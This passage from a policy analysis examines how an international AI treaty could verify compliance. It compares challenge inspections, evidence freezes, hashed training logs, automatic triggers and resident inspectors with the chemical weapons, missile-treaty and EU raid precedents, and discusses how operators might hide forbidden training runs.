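The Convention also allows the accuser to send an observer, if the inspected state agrees. Tucker notes that the observer does not have the same duty as the inspectors to protect sensitive information. In one British mock inspection, the person playing the observer had a list of intelligence to gather. The hosts confined the observer to a small room for the whole inspection. The observer then called a press conference and accused the hosts of concealing essential information.

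Inspectors could also take what they learned to a competitor. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector who had toured several companies' data centers would be an attractive hire for another AI company.

A freeze can force a company to keep records that a competitor then demands in court. News organizations suing OpenAI sought millions of the chats it had retained. Similarly, a company suing a competitor over trade secrets could persuade a government to request an inspection, then ask for job logs that the competitor would normally have deleted.

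There appears to be no documented case of anyone using a challenge inspection, or an accompanying freeze, to harm a commercial rival. This is weak reassurance, because OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no state had requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997. Such a request would also do little commercial harm, since the inspected plant can keep working. Rivals would be much more tempted to abuse an AI treaty that stopped 100,000 chips on request.

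Routine chemical inspections have a more encouraging record on protecting secrets. Levy (UNIDIR's *Disarmament Forum*, 1999) counted 430 of these inspections by March 1999, about 140 at industrial sites, and concluded that inspectors could do their work while protecting companies' proprietary data.

### Who can stop a bad request?

The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* allows abusive inspection requests to be blocked, but deliberately makes this hard. Under Article IX, the Executive Council has 12 hours to stop a request it considers "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of this Convention". Blocking a request takes three-quarters of all 41 members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If both sit on the council, 39 members remain, so the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them vote for it, abstain or miss the meeting.

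Absences are quite likely. Tucker points out that many representatives work in Brussels, while the OPCW is in The Hague, and might not get instructions from their governments in time. Before the vote, the OPCW's Director-General checks only that the request contains the required information, and can help the accuser complete it.

In an AI treaty with the same filter, a freeze that began as soon as the accuser filed its request could last 12 hours before the council stopped it. That would cost $2.4 million at the site in the $2 example. Delaying the freeze until after the vote would avoid this cost, but would give the suspect up to 12 hours to destroy evidence if a council member told it about the request.

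After an inspection, the council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request one. If so, the council must consider whether the accuser should bear "any of the financial implications" of the inspection, but it does not have to make the accuser pay. Article IX gives the inspected site no right to compensation.

If the accuser paid only for the inspection, the sum might be too small to deter anyone. According to Levy, the OPCW budgeted about $30 million for some 300 inspections in 1999, or about $100,000 each. Even if a challenge inspection cost ten times as much, the accuser would pay $1 million for causing a $24 million loss. The council might also struggle to prove that a wrong accusation was abuse rather than an honest mistake, because a malicious accuser can invent a plausible suspicion.

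### Quotas, secrecy and compensation

Annual quotas would limit the damage without requiring anyone to prove a motive. Article IX sets no limit on challenge requests, but the Convention caps some routine inspections. A country receives at most 20 a year at plants handling Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in large quantities. Twenty stops of five days each would idle a data center for 100 days a year and cost $480 million in the $2 example, so a treaty that stopped chips would need a much lower cap.

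If the rules capped only the number of inspections each government could request, ten governments could still take turns against the same company. Capping the requests for each site would prevent this, but a guilty operator could ask a friendly government to use up the year's requests in January, when the site had nothing to hide. A safer rule might cap each government's requests and require stronger evidence for a second inspection of the same site.

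Neutral inspectors would make it harder to use an inspection for spying. An accuser cannot choose individual OPCW inspectors, though it can recommend what expertise the team should have. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a neutral body's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated. In their database of 33 treaties, multilateral agreements used inspectors from an international institution about 47 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for bilateral ones. But neutral inspectors cannot prevent the losses from a badly timed freeze, because those losses begin before the inspectors arrive.

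Confidentiality rules can protect much of what the inspectors learn. After a challenge inspection, the team seals its raw data and may not share it with outsiders. Every member state receives the final report, but the OPCW keeps confidential details in a secure annex. But Tucker warns that information is likely to leak from the Executive Council, because its members generally pass on what they hear to their governments.

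An AI treaty could reduce this risk by keeping the preserved records at the data center and letting inspectors see only those relevant to the accusation. It could also bar inspectors from working for AI companies for a year or two after they leave, although this would make it even harder to recruit them.

Compensation would help an innocent company that lost money because of an accuser's honest mistake. Member states could pay into a common fund, which would cover the cost of idle hours if inspectors found no violation. The fund could recover the money from the accuser if the council found abuse. Ten five-day stops a year at sites like the one in the example would cost the fund $240 million.

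The fund would sometimes pay a guilty operator that had destroyed the evidence in time. It could refuse to pay anyone who broke the freeze or left unexplained gaps in the logs, but an operator that also hid the breach or the gaps would still profit. Asking accusers for a deposit instead would discourage frivolous requests, but also well-founded ones from poorer governments.

### Too few requests

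Stricter safeguards against abuse could make governments even more reluctant to use a right they have so far avoided. The OPCW's 2025 update says governments have instead asked for other kinds of missions, including in Germany, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

Diplomatic custom discourages surprise requests. The Convention urges governments to try to settle their doubts privately first, and a government that receives a question has ten days to answer. Tucker writes that many countries would consider a request without such talks a "slap in the face". But the private question may prompt a violator to remove evidence, so a freeze that began only with the formal request could start ten days too late.

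Member states have also neglected some preparations for an inspection. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not designated points of entry, and 107 had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies inspectors could use.

### Could an alarm replace the accuser?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers for AI inspections, an idea that came out of a two-day research event held by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026. A global monitoring network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud services, along with information that companies volunteered. An anomaly in the data could trigger an inspection without any government having to make an accusation.

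Their point about violators backed by a great power could help explain why nobody requested an inspection of Russian-backed Syria after the 2018 attack on Douma, but it does not explain why nobody has requested an inspection of any other country. An automatic trigger would also help with some other obstacles, since no accuser would have to reveal its intelligence or fear a retaliatory request.

The proposal doesn't specify how to set the triggers, and whether they work could depend on how that is done. A network that checked 1,000 innocent sites every week and wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 checks would produce 52 false alarms a year. If each alarm stopped a site like the one in the $2 example for five days, the stops would cost $1.25 billion a year.

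Product launches and new training runs could set off many of these alarms, because they can suddenly change a site's power use and network traffic. A badly designed trigger might therefore freeze companies just when a malicious rival would want them frozen. A rival could also try to set off an alarm by hacking a power meter or filing a false report of a chip sale.

A violator that knew the thresholds could try to stay below them by spreading a run over several sites or slowing it down. It could also decline to volunteer data. An undeclared site with its own power plant might not appear in the electricity data, though its chip purchases could still raise suspicion.

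It would be safer for an alarm to start a cheap form of preservation, such as blocking deletion, while inspectors looked into the cause. In the storage example, keeping one run's checkpoints for a month after each of the 52 false alarms would cost about $1.8 million in total. The inspectors' organization could then decide whether to send a team or pause any chips, without waiting for a government to make an accusation. But a government could still refuse to admit the team, as Russia did under New START in 2022.

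## Can a freeze replace getting inspectors there quickly?

An accusation or an alarm could start a freeze within minutes, while inspectors may need days to reach the site. If the freeze reliably protected the evidence, a treaty could allow that delay and would not need chartered aircraft or inspectors who live at the site. Whether a freeze can reliably protect the evidence depends on what happens in two separate parts of the time between notice and the inspectors' arrival.

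### The head start and the wait

The head start is the time between notice of an inspection and the freeze taking effect. The wait is the time from the freeze until inspectors arrive or, for records, until they get inside. Under the INF Treaty, the head start was one hour and the wait about eight. New START kept the one-hour head start but allowed a wait of 23 hours. Under the chemical weapons timetable, a government that used all the time allowed would have a 24-hour head start, followed by a 96-hour wait before inspectors got access.

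A freeze cannot save anything the operator destroys during the head start. The first condition for a freeze to replace quick access by inspectors is therefore that the evidence outlasts the head start. A treaty can meet this condition by relying on durable evidence or by shortening the head start, for instance with equipment that blocks deletion as soon as notice arrives.

Until inspectors arrive, the freeze is only an instruction to the suspect, and a guilty operator will ignore it if nobody would notice. So the freeze needs independent monitoring, which could come from a person at the gate, a satellite or the company at the other end of a cable.

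A witness who sees a closed truck leave still doesn't know whether it was empty. Inspectors also need a baseline recorded before notice of the inspection, such as a list of missiles or a hash held abroad, to compare with what they find. A good baseline can partly replace the witness, because inspectors who arrive late can still tell what is missing.

The last condition is a penalty for gaps. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography that cheats who want to stay hidden will hold back if the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty for getting caught, exceeds what they would gain. If hiding a training run is worth $500 million to an operator and the chance of detection is 90 percent, the penalty has to exceed about $556 million. The rule does not cover a government that no longer minds getting caught, like Iraq when it drove the calutrons out of Falluja with inspectors at the gate.

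| Regime | Head start | Does the evidence outlast it? | Independent witness | Earlier baseline | Penalty for gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile treaties | 1 hour | Mostly | Satellites, at intervals | Declared inventory | None fixed |
| Chemical weapons challenge | 24 hours | Some residue, few papers | Possibly none until hour 48 | None at undeclared sites | None fixed |
| Iraq, 1991–1998 | Often hours or days | Some equipment, few papers | Aircraft, inspectors at gates | Unreliable declarations | Embargo, air strikes |
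| EU competition raids | Minutes | Most files | Inspectors in the building | Other firms' copies | Up to 1% of turnover |
| US litigation holds | None on paper, over two years for Google's chats | Partly | Usually none | Other people's copies | Adverse inference, if intentional |
| US brokers' records | None, since the duty is permanent | Yes, if recorded | Sometimes a storage company | List of required records | Fines |
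| Logs with hashes sent abroad | Up to 10 minutes | Hashes yes, contents perhaps not | Foreign recipients | The hashes | Whatever the treaty sets |

EU raids come closest to meeting all four conditions, but they do so by putting inspectors in the building at the start, so they are little help in judging whether a freeze works when inspectors arrive slowly. The missile treaties are better evidence that a freeze can partly replace speed, since New START relied on one to cover a much longer wait. Washington and Moscow could accept this because a missile is hard to move unseen and each side had a list of the other's missiles. Nobody knows whether the freeze would have worked against a determined cheat.

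### One training run, three timetables

Suppose a declared site with 10,000 H100 accelerators carried out the forbidden 28-hour run from the earlier example, from 8 a.m. on Saturday to noon on Sunday. It saved a 14-terabyte checkpoint every hour, 28 in all. A recorder keeps the last 72 hours of network traffic, and the site can send out 100 gigabits per second. Notice arrives at noon on Monday. The operator will break any rule if it expects to get away with it.

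An AI treaty could copy the chemical weapons timetable, which would let inspectors in at hour 120. It could copy the INF Treaty instead, with a freeze after one hour and inspectors inside at hour nine. Or it could let inspectors in at hour 48 and require the operator to send the root of its job log abroad every ten minutes, all year round. The log would include a hash of every checkpoint. Cankaya lists a similar rule, which also covers hashes of the training data, among those that rival governments might agree on.

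| Evidence | Chemical weapons timetable, hour 120 | One-hour freeze, hour 9 | Logs with hashes abroad, hour 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Deleted | Deleted | Deleted, but 28 hashes survive abroad |
| Job records | Deleted or rewritten | Deleted or rewritten | Deleted or unchanged |
| Traffic recording | Deleted | Deleted | Deleted |
| Chips | Mostly there | There | Mostly there |
| Power company's readings | Survive | Survive | Survive |

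Under the chemical weapons timetable, the operator does not have to record departing vehicles until noon on Tuesday, and no rule requires it to keep its files. It can send the final checkpoint to another site, delete everything else by Monday evening and spend the rest of the week preparing an alibi. In 120 hours, the same chips could complete an innocent 28-hour run four times, and the operator could backdate the checkpoints to the previous weekend. The power company's readings would support the false story because the chips were busy that weekend.

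An innocent operator would also suffer, because it would lose a recording that might have cleared it. Its recorder would begin overwriting Saturday's traffic at 8 a.m. on Tuesday and would erase the last of the weekend run by noon on Wednesday.

If the freeze starts an hour after the request, the guilty operator can still send out the final checkpoint in 19 minutes, delete the rest, and obey the freeze fully from 1 p.m. When the inspectors arrive at 9 p.m., they find the chips and power readings but no records of the run. Their quick arrival still helps somewhat, because nine hours is too short for a new 28-hour alibi run on these chips and leaves staff less time to agree on a story. However, the operator could have prepared an alibi run in advance. The innocent operator does much better, because the inspectors arrive before its recorder has overwritten anything from the weekend.

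With hashes held abroad, the inspectors get inside at noon on Wednesday, 39 hours later than under the one-hour freeze. But they know the operator listed 28 checkpoints from one weekend job and now can't produce any of them. The operator can't fix this with a new alibi run, because the new checkpoints would have different hashes. The inspectors can prove that the operator broke its duty to keep records, though they still can't prove that the missing model was a forbidden one. They would have learned little more by getting inside on Monday night, so in this case the records made up for the delay.

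The duty that made the difference was already in force when the run began on Saturday, so a freeze ordered on Monday would have added little. The result also depends on the operator having logged the job. Inspectors would need another check, such as compute accounting, to find an unlogged job.

Preserving records is a poor substitute for getting inspectors there quickly if the danger is a run that has not finished. Based on figures from Scher and colleagues, 100,000 H100s could reach the group's proposed training limit in about 2.8 hours. Such a site could complete eight consecutive forbidden runs during a 24-hour wait. A log might show these runs afterwards, but somebody would have to enforce a pause to prevent them.

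### Hidden sites, early warnings and broken sensors

The most serious objection is that the operator of an undeclared site sends no hashes to anyone. Inspectors would have no baseline and usually no witness, so they could again only hope that the operator obeys the freeze.

Finding hidden sites before anyone needs to inspect them would solve part of the problem. Scher and colleagues rate satellite and aerial surveillance as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 H100s or more, somewhat useful at 1,000, and not useful at 100. They rate power monitoring as useful only at 10,000 or more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that suppliers' documents could expose a hidden site, since a data center needs many specialized parts besides chips.

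Wasil and colleagues list ways around these methods, such as building underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water, or putting the data center inside a power plant.

Small sites are harder to detect, but they compute more slowly. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need almost 12 days to reach the proposed limit, and a cluster of 100 would need 117 days. A longer run gives employees more time to report it, but several hidden sites could share the run and finish it sooner. The chips for such sites may already exist. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

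Once another government suspects a hidden site, inspectors need to arrive quickly. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a cluster of more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility is a violation, so inspectors would only have to find the chips. But 1,000 chips fit in 125 servers, and a determined crew could probably truck those away within a day or two. A freeze on vehicles would be useful here if someone could watch the gates.

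A second objection is that the suspect may hear about the request early. The same draft makes this quite likely, because a government that raises a concern must also notify the one it suspects, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain itself. If the accuser waits for the explanation and the Executive Council then calls for an inspection, the suspect could have six days between first hearing of the suspicion and opening the site.

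Hashes held abroad would keep the operator from rewriting old records during those days, but not from deleting them or moving servers. A treaty could reduce that risk by starting the preservation duty when the complaint arrives, much as American companies must preserve evidence once they expect a lawsuit.

An operator could also disable the monitoring equipment. Cankaya argues that this is harder than it sounds, because the operator would also have to forge the foreign equipment's output, or the missing hashes would reveal the shutdown. However, a government could secretly rehearse an attack for months on a copy of the equipment and use the attack only once it worked reliably.

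A crude attack on a sensor may be enough if the operator can pass it off as a fault. Someone then has to inspect the dead sensor soon, because a site with 100,000 chips needs less than three hours without monitoring for a forbidden run. Logs can therefore create a need for fast visits. Cankaya would have the two sides agree beforehand on a procedure for investigating faults, with more disclosure at each step until they can tell an error from cheating. This would help settle the dispute, but it would not show what the chips had computed while the sensor was down.

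Moving hardware is easier to guard against at a declared site. The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids destroying chips without supervision, and counts a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. An operator therefore couldn't explain 500 missing chips by claiming to have scrapped them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that governments could set up joint monitoring of data-center gates in less than two years, and that existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could use them.

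#### Could inspectors just live there?

Resident inspectors would address several of these objections. They could watch the gates as soon as notice was given, check a failed sensor within minutes and see whether anyone was removing servers. They would still need the logs, because they could not tell what a chip was computing by looking at it.

Staffing would be the main difficulty. At Votkinsk, 30 Americans watched one factory. At that rate, a hundred data centers would need 3,000 inspectors, whereas Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the OPCW's whole inspectorate at about 100 people. The American nuclear regulator uses fewer people per site, keeping two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, according to Scher and colleagues. Two per site would mean 200 inspectors for a hundred data centers, but two people can't guard every gate around the clock.

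Governments would probably also resist having inspectors at the most sensitive sites. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets those sites rely more on automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access. This may be unavoidable, but a government might well hide a forbidden run at such a site.

Resident inspectors reduce the arrival time to nearly zero, so they do not show that a freeze can replace speed. Cankaya's hash-based design also depends on a permanent presence. It assumes that cameras, sensors or possibly guards continuously monitor the perimeter, the cabling and everyone who enters. The visiting inspectors can take longer to arrive because the site is already being monitored.

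Satellites and power meters could do some of that monitoring from outside. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts at full load, before counting cooling and other equipment, so a meter could show whether an operator had paused them. It could not show whether the operator was deleting files, which takes hardly any power. Satellites can help enforce a ban on moving trucks or racks of servers, but enforcing a duty to keep records requires monitoring on the network or inside the building.

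### Notice and preservation in draft AI treaties

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed of the recent proposals discussed here. Its 24-hour limit for opening a suspected site matches New START's limit for delivering inspectors and is much shorter than the chemical weapons timetable. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every large declared cluster within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. If the trip from the airport took all 12 hours, inspectors would have the other 12 to get to the airport.

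The draft could also slow the team down by requiring both the accuser and the accused to approve the inspectors. It provides for lists of approved people, which should help if governments keep them up to date, but it has no rule for what happens if the accused objects to everyone available that day. The version in *If Anyone Builds It* needs only a majority vote to start an inspection and keeps the 24-hour timeframe.

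The draft covers records less completely. For training runs of moderate size, between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the operator must hand over its code and data for review before the run starts and provide checkpoints on request. This gives inspectors a good baseline for legal runs. A government that discovers a forbidden run must report it and halt it if it is still going, but the draft does not require anyone to keep the checkpoints. It also does not order an operator to stop deleting logs or sending out data when the council calls an inspection.

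Governments would have the most time to hide chips at the start, when they would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to list their large clusters and move them into declared facilities. Scher and colleagues would send people to the biggest data centers on the first day to stop anyone from smuggling out chips. They concede that dealing with smaller clusters in later stages might give governments more opportunities to hide some of them.

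Andersson Sundén and colleagues make continuous monitoring the main safeguard and on-site inspections the backstop. Slower travel by inspectors might be tolerable under that arrangement. But they set no notice period, propose no duty to preserve records, and leave the terms of access for later work.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes trial inspections that cover only the largest clusters and protect trade secrets. It predicts that strict inspections will take a long time to negotiate, as the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree on its model inspection agreement.

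Getting inspectors to a site quickly may be the more realistic choice for a treaty signed soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections, including surprise ones, as possible with today's methods, though they are labor-intensive and can't monitor a site continuously. It also describes an auditing framework by Brundage and colleagues, who do not think its strictest level is feasible yet. That level combines short-notice inspections with continuous monitoring designed to detect active deception.

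Much of the recent debate concerns Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which rival states restrict AI and inspect each other's data centers. Friedman, who criticizes the plan in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, writes that it calls for declarations and new monitoring equipment for about 99 percent of the world's AI computing power. Friedman also notes that, by the plan's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track.

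David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that if governments agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to close data centers and check compliance with inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would allow the data centers to reopen. While the chips were off, inspectors would mainly have to make sure that they stayed off and were not moved. Logs could replace some of the inspectors' presence only after the data centers were running again.
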